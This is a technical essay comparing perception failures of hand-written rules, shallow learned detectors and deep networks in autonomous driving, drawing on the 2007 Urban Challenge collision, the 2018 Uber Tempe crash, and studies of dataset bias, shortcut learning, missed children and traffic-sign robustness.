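Another rule made things worse. Talos normally left a buffer in front of and behind an obstacle in its lane, but not inside an intersection, because its developers assumed that obstacles there would be fixed objects such as signposts, traffic islands and overhanging trees. Skynet had stopped and reversed in the intersection, so Talos left no buffer for it.

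Talos also misjudged slow vehicles at other times that day. An hour and a half earlier, it had collided with Caroline, another team's car, which crept towards it while Talos tried to steer around what it treated as a stationary object. Later, Talos turned across the path of a third car, which it also treated as a creeping static obstacle.

### Phantom obstacles

Skynet was in the intersection for so long because of a different perception error. Its software had to work out which measurements belonged to which obstacle, and where each obstacle was. If *Z* stands for the measurements, *N* for their assignment to obstacles and *X* for the obstacles' positions and motion, the software split the problem into

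*p(N, X | Z) = p(N | Z) · p(X | N, Z)*.

It estimated the first factor by random sampling and the second with a bank of standard tracking filters. A wrong assignment could therefore make it track an obstacle that did not exist.

Skynet's turn took it close to a concrete barrier. Small variations in the laser clusters and the sampled assignments changed the barrier's estimated shape from one planning cycle to the next. The software had also drawn the lane too narrowly around the bend, so slight changes could make the planned path seem impossible, and the car kept braking. Then a wrong assignment put a phantom obstacle in the lane for about two seconds. Skynet's software classified the way as blocked, backed the car up by one length and began a recovery routine that relaxed its constraints step by step. Skynet ignored Talos as it came past because Talos was outside the lane Skynet had drawn,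 and Skynet's sideways-facing lidars could not measure velocity. It began tracking Talos as a moving obstacle only one second before the collision.

Skynet's estimate of a stationary barrier changed, which is brittleness in Abrecht and colleagues' sense, so that concern is not *new in kind*. We can't tell from the race whether it is *different in degree*, because nobody ran a deep network past the same barrier.

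Fletcher and colleagues see the two cars' errors as the result of opposite approaches to the same problem. Cornell's software settled on one assignment of sensor measurements to obstacles, which sometimes produced obstacles that weren't there, while MIT's required a strong velocity signal and so missed slow vehicles. The teams found one ordinary bug, which made the lane 3 metres too wide on Talos's map and let Talos drive up beside Skynet instead of queuing behind it. They regarded the other factors as hard trade-offs.

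Until June 2007, MIT's Talos classified objects as vehicles by their size and their closeness to a lane. In one test, sensor noise made it lose sight of a car waiting at an intersection. When the car reappeared, the software gave it a new identification number and treated it as a new arrival, so Talos went first, out of turn. The team then dropped the vehicle category so that no other part of the software could rely on a label that might be wrong.

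After the race, the teams ran a vehicle detector over Talos's recorded images. It found Skynet and the support car behind it in only some of the frames, and also reported vehicles among the trees. Even perfect detection would not always have distinguished a parked car from one about to pull away, because the two can look the same.

### Tempe, March 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the safety operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System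 and Pedestrian* (2019) lists Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The software's errors explain why the car did not brake by itself, but that was only part of why the woman died.

Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It then predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. The table gives the sequence the NTSB reconstructed from the car's data. The first detection came from radar and the later classifications from lidar.

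| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
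| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown rather than hard braking, because Uber had ruled out maximum braking when it could only make a collision less severe. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

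To stop in time, the car needed a correct prediction just over two seconds before impact, not counting computing and braking delays. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase it by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 miles an hour needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in just over two seconds. In its last prediction before that point, 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had the woman travelling along the road in the next lane.

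### Written rules and an unexplained classifier

The most damaging rule concerned memory. Whenever the class of an object changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Estimating a velocity takes at least two positions of the same object at different times:

*v ≈ (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)*.

After each change of label, the software had only one position for the object, so it could not determine that the object was moving. MIT's car had made a similar mistake at the intersection in 2007, when it treated a vehicle it had briefly lost as a new one. Uber's sensors continued to detect the woman, so its software lost only the label.

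Under another rule, the software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A second rule gave vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. Because of this second rule, the prediction was still wrong at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, even though the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to build up some history.

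The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. This omission is the best-known detail of the crash, but its direct effect is uncertain because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software might still have predicted a mid-block crossing from a person's observed velocity, as long as it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian.

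Why the software never did so is unclear. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report that supports the final one, attributes the failure to her position away from a crosswalk, and the final report repeats this. If that is correct, her position affected the classification, through either a written rule or something a model had learned. However, the final report's analysis states that the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks and failed only to predict that they would cross. It attributes the wrong label to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

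The technical report doesn't explain whether Uber trained the classifier or what kind of model it used. The final report mentions machine learning in a general remark about how companies develop automated driving. A trained model, possibly a deep network, may well have produced the changing labels, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Part of the instability may have come from another hand-written rule. The software combined its sensors using a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods and more recent observations, and the output of such a scheme can change when its preferred source does. Switching between sensors is probably not the whole explanation, since the lidar supplied every label from 5.2 seconds before impact onwards.

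Because of the hand-written rules, an unstable label led to a wrong prediction. If the software had kept the woman's earlier positions, it could have measured her movement across the road even while classifying her as a vehicle. A stable but wrong label might still have led the software to predict that she would move along the lane.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Their training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. Uber's staff knew about such pedestrians, but the software had no goal for them. Such a missing category is an old problem and fits none of the three labels. MIT's designers made a comparable omission when they left out stationary vehicles that may drive off.

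The Volvo had a second pedestrian detector, part of its factory-fitted emergency brake. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it did not test whether the detector would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night. In a track test by the British group Thatcham Research, the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

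### Changing the rules afterwards

Investigators could state each rule in a sentence once they knew it, and Uber could change it. By December 2018 the software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision.

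Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This result does not show what the rule changes would have achieved alone because, according to the NTSB, the new version also contained other changes. Something in the classification had probably changed, since remembering earlier positions does not by itself turn a "bicycle" into a "pedestrian".

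The investigators also depended on Uber to learn the rules. The company supplied the data and the replay, and its chief of staff sat on the NTSB's technical group. Hand-written rules are readable only to people with access to them, and in 2018 those were mostly Uber's own engineers.

A hand-written rule may be easy to change but hard to improve. MIT could have lowered its threshold to 1 metre per second by editing one number. Talos would then have classified Skynet as moving, but it would also have misclassified more stationary walls as moving. Uber had introduced its one-second delay to prevent needless hard braking. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

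Carmakers still make this compromise. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, while driving in the hands-free mode that Ford calls BlueCruise. Three people died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives driver inattention as the main cause of both crashes, together with alcohol in Philadelphia. It also describes a rule much like MIT's: above 65 miles an hour, the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never seen moving. Ford told investigators that signs, overpasses and bridge supports could otherwise cause sudden braking for no reason. (The US vehicle safety regulator gives the threshold as 62 miles an hour in NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025).)

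Both cars were travelling at more than 70 miles an hour, so the rule applied, but removing it might not have prevented the Philadelphia crash. The car's data covers the last two seconds and shows no stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, when the first one was 15 metres ahead. The separate emergency brake, which the speed rule did not restrict, needed a detection confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the recorded value was 0 throughout. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to reach the confidence needed to brake in these conditions, citing the high speed, the darkness, the stationary target and the movements of nearby vehicles.

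## Dataset bias: recognition tests from 2011 to the present

The hand-written rules in these crashes reflected their programmers' assumptions about traffic. A detector that learns from examples can also pick up errors from its data, for instance because the data include few children or come from a different camera. Abrecht and colleagues classify such concerns as specific to deep learning, but researchers had already measured the problem in 2011 using hand-designed features and a linear SVM.

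### Naming the dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros tested whether a program could identify which dataset a photograph came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visible world, the program would do little better than chance. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known datasets, described them with simple features such as thumbnails and HOG, and trained a linear SVM to identify the source. The best version correctly identified the source of new images 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

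This is partly unsurprising, since some datasets contained city streets and others landscapes, and some contained professional photographs and others snapshots. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The SVM still matched 61% of them to the right dataset, compared with 20% expected by chance. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

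A more relevant test for a carmaker is whether a detector trained on one dataset works on another. Torralba and Efros trained the HOG detector on each of six datasets and tested each version on all six. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks real objects above false alarms. For cars, the average score fell from 72.4% on a detector's own dataset to 44.8% on the others. For people, it fell from 71.1% to 45.6%. (The paper prints the relative drop for cars as 48%, but its averages give 38%.) The drop varied widely between datasets. The car detector trained on PASCAL VOC lost only 4% of its score on the other datasets, while the one trained on Caltech-101 fell from 100% to 22.2%.

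Part of the problem came from the negative examples, the images that show a detector what is not a car. The world contains too many kinds of non-car for a dataset to sample them properly. When Torralba and Efros kept each dataset's own cars but pooled the non-cars from all six, average precision fell by 16 to 20% for three of the datasets. Those detectors confused cars with objects that their own training data rarely or never contained.

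Adding training images from other datasets was an inefficient way to improve a detector. "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011) estimated that one LabelMe car was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL car for training a detector to be used on PASCAL. Modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would have taken about 50,000 LabelMe examples.

Torralba and Efros only partly blame the algorithms. If every car in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, no sensible learning method will classify a family saloon seen from the side as a car.

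### The same test with deep networks

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger image collections, partly to reduce this bias. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test on some of them, mainly YFCC, CC and DataComp. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while the other two draw on the wider web. The table compares the paper's results with the 2011 result.

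| Year and classifier | Datasets | Training images from each | Chance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, linear SVM | 12 | 1,000 | 8% | 39% |
| 2024, deep network | 3 | 1,000,000 | 33% | 84.7% |
| 2024, deep network | 6 | 1,000,000 | 17% | 69.2% |
| 2024, network with only 7,000 parameters | 3 | 1,000,000 | 33% | 72.4% |
| 2024, twenty human volunteers | 3 | Free to browse | 33% | 45.4% |

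These percentages can't be compared directly, because picking one dataset out of twelve is harder than picking one out of three, the collections are different, and the deep networks had a thousand times as many training images. The number of images matters a great deal. With 10,000 from each of the three datasets and no artificially varied copies, the network of Liu and He reached only 43.2%. So the table can't show that deep networks pick up dataset bias more readily than an SVM does, but it does show that bigger and more varied collections have not removed the bias, even though people can barely see it any more.

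*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) offers a closer comparison from the early years of deep learning, because it kept the linear SVM and changed only the features. It compared counts of hand-designed local edge patterns with numbers taken from the upper layers of a deep network, using the same twelve datasets for both (not quite the twelve from 2011). The deep features made the datasets easier to tell apart.

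Deep features can still transfer better between datasets than hand-designed ones. Tommasi and colleagues trained a car classifier on photographs of real cars and tested it on a collection of toy cars. Average precision was 9.7% with hand-designed features and 95.8% with deep features, so for cars the deep features nearly eliminated the difference between these two datasets.

Cows came out differently. A classifier trained on cows from ETH80, the collection with the toy cars, had these scores:

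| Features | Own dataset | Average on three others | Difference in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 29.8% | 2.2% | 27.6 | 93% |
| Deep | 91.9% | 5.6% | 86.3 | 94% |

The relative drop is almost the same, but the difference in points has tripled, so whether deep learning left the bias unchanged or made it much worse depends on the measure. Tommasi and colleagues favour a measure based on points, because a relative drop ignores how good the classifier was to begin with. But a classifier that scores 29.8% on familiar pictures has few points to lose. The deep version also scored slightly higher on the unfamiliar cows, though neither version scored well enough to be useful.

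Dataset bias is therefore not a new kind of problem. At least in this experiment, whether its severity has changed depends on the object and the measure.

### Content or traces of processing

A network can recognise a dataset by what its images show or by low-level traces of how they were processed. Liu and He tried to rule out processing as the explanation by blurring the images, adding noise, shifting the colours and lowering the resolution. Accuracy fell only to between 68% and 81%, so they concluded that the networks used more than low-level traces.

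Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think this test missed the most important trace. Datasets differ in the original size of their images, and resizing the images for a network leaves slight distortions that depend on that size. To check, they generated 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from. The networks assigned 75 to 83% of the textures to DataComp. Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted real images into three groups by content, using features from a network trained without dataset labels. The groups matched the actual datasets for only 46.95% of the images, not far above chance.

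That seems to understate how much the content differs. Sorting images into three natural groups may separate people from products, for example, but miss smaller differences that are just as consistent. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) had a language model describe each image in one sentence, then gave only the sentences to a text classifier. The classifier named the right dataset 63.8% of the time. The sentences contain no resizing distortions, so the content of the images must differ too.

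Zeng and colleagues also replaced every image with a picture of its HOG features and trained a deep network on those pictures. It reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 82.0% on the full images. Nearly all the information that distinguishes these datasets therefore remains after the hand-designed step of the 2005 pedestrian detector. They did not test how much of this information a linear SVM could use.

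### Horses and a copyright tag

A classifier has learned a *shortcut* when it relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its data. Torralba and Efros noted in 2011 that boats in photographs are nearly always on water, and worried that a classifier might learn to recognise the water.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found exactly that, along with something stranger. They compared a deep network with a Fisher-vector classifier, one of the best methods of the preceding years. A Fisher vector starts from hand-designed descriptions of many small patches in an image. A statistical model, fitted to the training images, represents *K* typical kinds of patch. For each kind, the method records how common it is in the new image and how the patches differ from the typical one in their average and spread. If each patch description has *D* numbers,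 the result is a list of

*(1 + 2D) K*

numbers for the whole image, which a linear SVM turns into a score. Like the HOG detector, this classifier combines hand-designed features with a simple trained decision, although training also selects the typical patches.

The neural network and the Fisher-vector classifier both had to find twenty kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images. The network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.12% against 59.99%, but on horses they were almost equal, at 81.60% and 80.45%. Bach and colleagues then used heatmaps, which divide a classifier's score among the pixels of the image, to see what the scores depended on. The network's score came mainly from the horse. In the example they show, the Fisher-vector classifier's score came almost entirely from the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. When they removed the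 tag, the network's heatmap hardly changed, while the Fisher-vector classifier's changed completely.

To measure reliance on surroundings more generally, Bach and colleagues used the rectangle that human labellers had drawn around each object. If *R* is the share of the score that belongs to a pixel, the *outside-inside relevance ratio* is

*μ = (average R outside the rectangle) / (average R inside it)*.

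A ratio near zero means that the score depends on the object, and a ratio of one means that a background pixel counts as much as one on the object. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vectors, especially for boats and aeroplanes. The measure is rough because the rectangle around a climbing aeroplane also contains a lot of sky.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019), by several of the same researchers, examined the tag further. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". It had gone unnoticed for years, even though the whole dataset has 9,963 images, few enough for one person to look through.

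The older technique had the worse shortcut in this comparison, but depth may not be the reason. Bach and colleagues trained the Fisher-vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007. For the deep network, they took one that others had trained on a large image collection and adjusted it on PASCAL VOC 2012, so the two classifiers learned from different horse images. The network also worked on lower-resolution images, in which a small line of text may have been hard to make out. Finally, the comparison covers only PASCAL VOC. The Fisher-vector classifier would not have had this shortcut in a dataset without copyright tags, and the network might have learned a shortcut from a dataset with some other quirk.

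The network had a shortcut of its own. It needed square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the pictures that were not square. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network partly used it to recognise them. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps. Another example is that Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks assigned textures to DataComp even though the textures contained nothing to recognise.

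Shortcut learning is thus another old concern. Even hand-written rules can depend on surroundings. For example, the developers of MIT's Talos assumed that anything stationary in an intersection was a fixed object such as a signpost. But someone wrote that rule down, unlike the copyright tag, which nobody had chosen as a cue.

### Missed children

The older image collections and the newer driving datasets both contain few children. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets and described children and wheelchair users as extremely underrepresented. This raises the questions of whether detectors miss these groups more often as a result, and whether any such difference began with deep networks.

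Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, used published results for 33 detectors on the test images of the INRIA Person Dataset, which shows people in streets and other urban scenes. He labelled each person as a child or an adult. Twenty-seven of the detectors, including the 24 most accurate, missed children more often than adults. Only two of the 33 were deep networks, so the finding is almost entirely about older detectors with hand-designed features.

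The average gap was about 4 percentage points, and 7 for the 24 most accurate detectors. The table shows how it varied. AdaBoost, the most common classifier in the group, combines many simple tests into a weighted vote. "Channels" are versions of the image filtered for properties such as colour or edge strength.

| Group of detectors | Number | Gap in points | Miss rate of children divided by that of adults |
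|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: linear SVM | 4 | 3 | 1.06 |
| Classifier: AdaBoost | 19 | 3 | 1.29 |
| Classifier: deep network | 2 | 11 | 1.86 |
| Features: HOG | 6 | 3 | 1.15 |
| Features: channels | 13 | 4 | 1.31 |
| Training data: INRIA | 21 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Training data: INRIA and Caltech | 6 | 10 | 1.71 |
| Training data: extended INRIA set | 2 | −8 | 0.90 |

The two deep networks had the widest gap of any classifier type, but two detectors are too few to establish a difference. Training data seems to matter at least as much. All six detectors trained on the INRIA and Caltech data had above-average gaps, and at least four of them were not deep networks. (The paper's table gives this group a gap of 10 points, but its text gives 7.) The detectors trained on the extended INRIA set missed children less often than adults, but there were only two of them.

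All of these figures are based on about 40 children, who make up 7% of the 589 labelled people in the test images. A gap of 4 percentage points therefore corresponds to fewer than two children. The agreement among the 27 detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same children.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight deep detectors on driving images from Europe and the United States. In the October 2024 version, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 points. All eight had a significant gap. This test set is larger, but still only 591 of the more than 20,000 people with age labels are children.

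It would be wrong to put 4 and 20 points side by side and conclude that deep learning made things five times worse. The pictures, the people and the way of calculating miss rates all differ. Even among the eight deep detectors, the gap can mean quite different things:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
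| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

CSP has the smallest gap of the eight detectors, but it misses almost twice as many children as Faster RCNN, so Faster RCNN would be the better choice for protecting children. Brandão found a similar pattern in his own data, where the most accurate detector had a very wide gap but still detected more children than the second most accurate.

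The overall gap also depends on the mix of day and night images. Li and colleagues report a gap of 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night, both larger than the combined 20.14. The combined gap is smaller because a smaller share of the children than of the adults appear in night images, where the detectors miss more people of any age.

Researchers have not settled why detectors miss children. The training data may contain too few of them. Children are also smaller, and Li and colleagues found that the people all the detectors missed tended to occupy few pixels. Both studies left out the most distant and hidden pedestrians, which reduces the effect of size but doesn't remove it. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the two explanations. If size is the main cause, the problem probably affects every kind of camera-based detector, including hand-written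 ones. The ARGO program, for instance, discarded any candidate whose height fell outside its set limits.

For now, age bias is clearly not a new kind of problem. To show that its degree has changed, researchers would need to test old and new detectors on images of the same children.

### Wrong labels

The remaining concerns in Bosch's data category are wrong labels, leakage between training and test data, and data from the wrong sensor or place, all of which can occur without a deep network.

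Torralba and Efros listed label bias among the causes of their results in 2011, because different people give different names to the same thing. The way an SVM learns shows why this matters. Let *y* be +1 for a window labelled "pedestrian" and −1 for any other, and let *f(x)* be the detector's score. Training adds up the penalties

*max(0, 1 − y f(x))*

over all windows. If somebody has labelled a pedestrian as background, the penalty grows as the score for that window becomes more correct, so training pushes the weights in the wrong direction. A rule-based program has no training labels to get wrong, but engineers still need correct labels to measure how well it works.

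Deep networks may be able to fit more wrong labels than linear classifiers can. In a control experiment, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. The samples did not differ systematically, so the labels were arbitrary. With 10,000 images in each sample, the network still learned all 30,000 labels perfectly, but it did no better than chance on new images. Training failed with 100,000 images in each sample, or when they varied the images artificially. A linear classifier with 3,780 inputs can fit every possible labelling of at most 3,781 windows. On a large dataset, it will therefore tend to leave some mislabelled windows on the wrong side of its boundary, where an engineer can find them, while a network may memorise them. This suggests a difference in degree, but the experiment measured memorisation, not the harm that wrong labels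 do to a pedestrian detector.

### Leakage

Torralba and Efros already described a form of leakage they called "creeping overfitting", in which researchers gradually fit their methods to a test set they reuse. They mentioned two remedies in use at the time: changing the dataset regularly, or keeping the test set private and limiting how often each team could submit results. The Caltech benchmark for pedestrian detection used the second.

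Hand-written programs can have the same problem, because an engineer who adjusts thresholds until a program performs well on certain recordings can't use those recordings to show that it works. Overlap between training and test images could be more misleading for a deep network than for a linear SVM, since a network that has memorised an image will also get it right in the test. But the old remedies still work on a deep network, so *remedy lost* does not apply. They are harder to use when developers start from a network that somebody else has trained on a huge web collection, because the developers may not know which images the collection contained.

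### The wrong car park

Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a drastic example of mismatched training and test data in a paper from Ford, *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation*. They trained a deep network to find empty parking spaces, using daytime pictures from a car park in Dearborn, Michigan. The network scored 91.4% on other pictures from the same car park, but zero on pictures from one in Palo Alto, California. These scores are F-measures, which combine the share of empty spaces the network found with the share of its detections that were correct.

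Their lane-detection experiments suggest that variety in training data makes a large difference. TuSimple is a small dataset of daytime motorway scenes, while CULane is much larger and also covers towns, country roads, bad weather and night.

| Training data | Test data | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | TuSimple | 85.6% |
| TuSimple | CULane | 3.2% |
| CULane | CULane | 60.9% |
| CULane | TuSimple | 49.8% |

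The network trained on CULane scores worse on its own dataset but is far more useful on other data, which readers couldn't predict from the first row alone. Jaipuria and colleagues tested no classical lane or parking detector, so their figures don't show whether one would have done better in Palo Alto. The HOG detector's losses in 2011 show that a shallow learned detector can have the same problem. Rules can too if they depend on the sensor, as the bounded lidar algorithm does.

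### The need for more data

Torralba and Efros trained each HOG detector on 100 objects and 1,000 negative examples. They had already noticed that each further improvement required many times the existing data, so the need for large amounts of data also predates deep networks. Datasets have since grown much larger. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, the KITTI dataset of 2012 has about 6,300 labelled people in its training images, and EuroCity Persons of 2019 has about 171,000 in its training and validation images.

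Labelling becomes a serious constraint at this size. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had the resources to label the attributes of only about 140,000 people and vehicles, a fraction of those in their six datasets. They had at least five people label 6% of these 140,000 to check for disagreement. Searching the images by eye for oddities like the copyright tag also becomes impractical, and it had failed even with fewer than 10,000 images.

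Developers can generate images instead of collecting them, but generated images may have the same bias as the originals. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of three web collections. A classifier matched the generated images to the right collection 77.6% of the time, almost as often as it did with real ones. Jaipuria and colleagues had more success because they decided what their data lacked. They simulated car parks with different shadows, ground surfaces and damaged markings, and used a network to make the pictures look realistic. When such images replaced half of the training data, the score in Palo Alto rose from zero to 32.4%, but the network still missed almost four out of five empty spaces.

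## Rain, blur and noise: traffic-sign classifiers compared

Rain, a dirty lens or a faulty video link can damage the picture and cause a detector to fail, even in the town where its developers trained it. The output changes although the sign's meaning does not, a clear example of what Abrecht and colleagues call brittleness. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested six simple trained classifiers and a small convolutional network, which scans an image with learned filters, on the same damaged pictures of traffic signs.

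### Twelve kinds of damage

The researchers started with 49 videos of Belgian streets and made matching ones with a game engine. They used visual-effects software to damage whole scenes, then cut out the signs. The result was about 2.2 million pictures of 14 types of sign. The damage came in twelve kinds: loss of colour, lens blur, Gaussian blur, codec error, darkening, overexposure, a dirty lens, noise, rain, shadow, snow and haze. (A codec error is a fault in video compression that can shift parts of the picture.)

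Each condition, such as rain or blur, has five levels of severity. According to *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019), the researchers set these levels by eye, separately for each condition. Level 1 does not affect how well a person can see the signs, while level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see. It is therefore fair to compare two classifiers at the same level of rain. Comparing results for rain with results for blur is less informative, because the difference partly depends on where the researchers set the levels.

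All seven classifiers were trained on 7,292 undamaged pictures of real signs. The test used 3,334 real pictures for each kind and level of damage, or 200,040 in total. Training and test pictures came from different videos, which guards against leakage, but only about fifteen videos were left for testing. Many of the 3,334 pictures therefore show the same sign in successive frames, so the test covers far fewer than 3,334 separate signs.

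### Seven classifiers

Six of the classifiers combine one of three inputs (the pixels' grey values, their colour values, or HOG features) with one of two decision methods. One method is a softmax classifier, which computes a linear score for each type of sign and turns the scores into probabilities. The other is a set of SVMs, one for each type of sign. Their radial basis kernel allows a curved boundary between two classes, unlike the linear SVM in the 2005 pedestrian detector. Only the two HOG classifiers are shallow learned detectors in the sense used so far, since the other four work on raw pixels.

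The network has two convolutional layers and two further layers before its final softmax step. It was small even in 2017, and the networks in current cars have far more layers and much more training data, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

### How much accuracy the classifiers lost

Temel and colleagues plot accuracy as curves and give few numbers in the text, so the table lists the drops in accuracy they state and the differences they describe between classifiers.

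| Damage | Stated loss at the severe levels | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Codec error | At least 46% for every classifier | At least 30% already lost at level 1 |
| Lens blur, Gaussian blur, overexposure | At least 27% for every classifier | More even decline |
| Loss of colour | At least 10% with colour or HOG inputs | No effect on grey-value classifiers |
| Darkening | A few percent at most | Similar for all |
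| Noise | Not stated | HOG and the network decline more evenly than the pixel classifiers |
| Rain | Not stated | Steepest drop at level 1 for colour, HOG and the network |
| Snow | Not stated | All end at a similar accuracy |
| Haze | Not stated | HOG declines steadily, the others hold up better |

The paper does not specify whether "46%" means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. A classifier that starts at 80% would be left with 34% in the first case and 43% in the second. The team's code page, OLIVES Lab's *CURE-TSR*, gives one absolute accuracy, 81.25% on a test set in a sample run of the network. The page does not specify what damage, if any, the test images had.

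Even without exact accuracies, the results show that brittleness is not specific to deep learning. Blur lowered the accuracy of the HOG classifiers, which use hand-designed features, by at least 27%, and codec errors lowered it by at least 46%.

### Why the damage affects classifiers differently

Loss of colour is the simplest case. It does not affect a grey-value classifier, which has already discarded the colour. It harms the HOG classifiers, although HOG describes edges, because some edges exist only in colour. If the red and blue parts of a no-parking sign are about equally bright, the edge between them largely disappears in a grey picture.

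Darkening did little harm because the researchers rescaled each picture first. If *x* is the list of pixel values and darkening multiplies all of them by the same factor *a*, then

*ax / ‖ax‖ = x / ‖x‖*,

so the rescaled picture is the same as before. Overexposure is different because a camera has a maximum brightness. Once the digits on a speed-limit sign and the background around them have both reached it, no rescaling can separate them again. Like the airbag that could not distinguish a pothole from a crash, the classifier receives the same input for two different situations.

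Blur weakens the edges that HOG measures. Gaussian blur of width *σ* turns a sharp step in brightness of height *h* into a ramp whose steepest slope is

*h / (σ√(2π))*,

or about *0.4h/σ*, so doubling the blur halves the edge strength. HOG partly compensates for this, because its rescaling cancels any weakening that affects all edges equally. It cannot compensate when edges spread into neighbouring cells or the strokes of a digit merge. Small signs suffer most. The signs in this dataset range from 3 by 7 to 206 by 277 pixels, and the same blur may erase a distant sign while barely affecting a close one.

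Noise makes HOG detect false edges, even on a blank surface. HOG finds edges by subtracting neighbouring pixels, and if each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation *s*, their difference has noise with standard deviation *√2 s*. Edge strengths are never negative, so the false edges add up in HOG's histograms. A linear classifier on raw pixels adds positive and negative errors, which partly cancel.

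*Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring* (2026), a comparison outside driving, supports the distinction. It tested thirteen methods of judging how symmetrical an image is. HOG's one weakness was noise, which lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.71, while the best deep features stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 under blur, noise and compression. Ordinary JPEG compression lowered no method's score by more than 0.02, even at low quality. This suggests that codec errors do so much damage in the traffic-sign test because they move parts of the picture. Temel and colleagues point out that a sign may shift entirely out of its cropped picture, in which case no classifier could recognise it.

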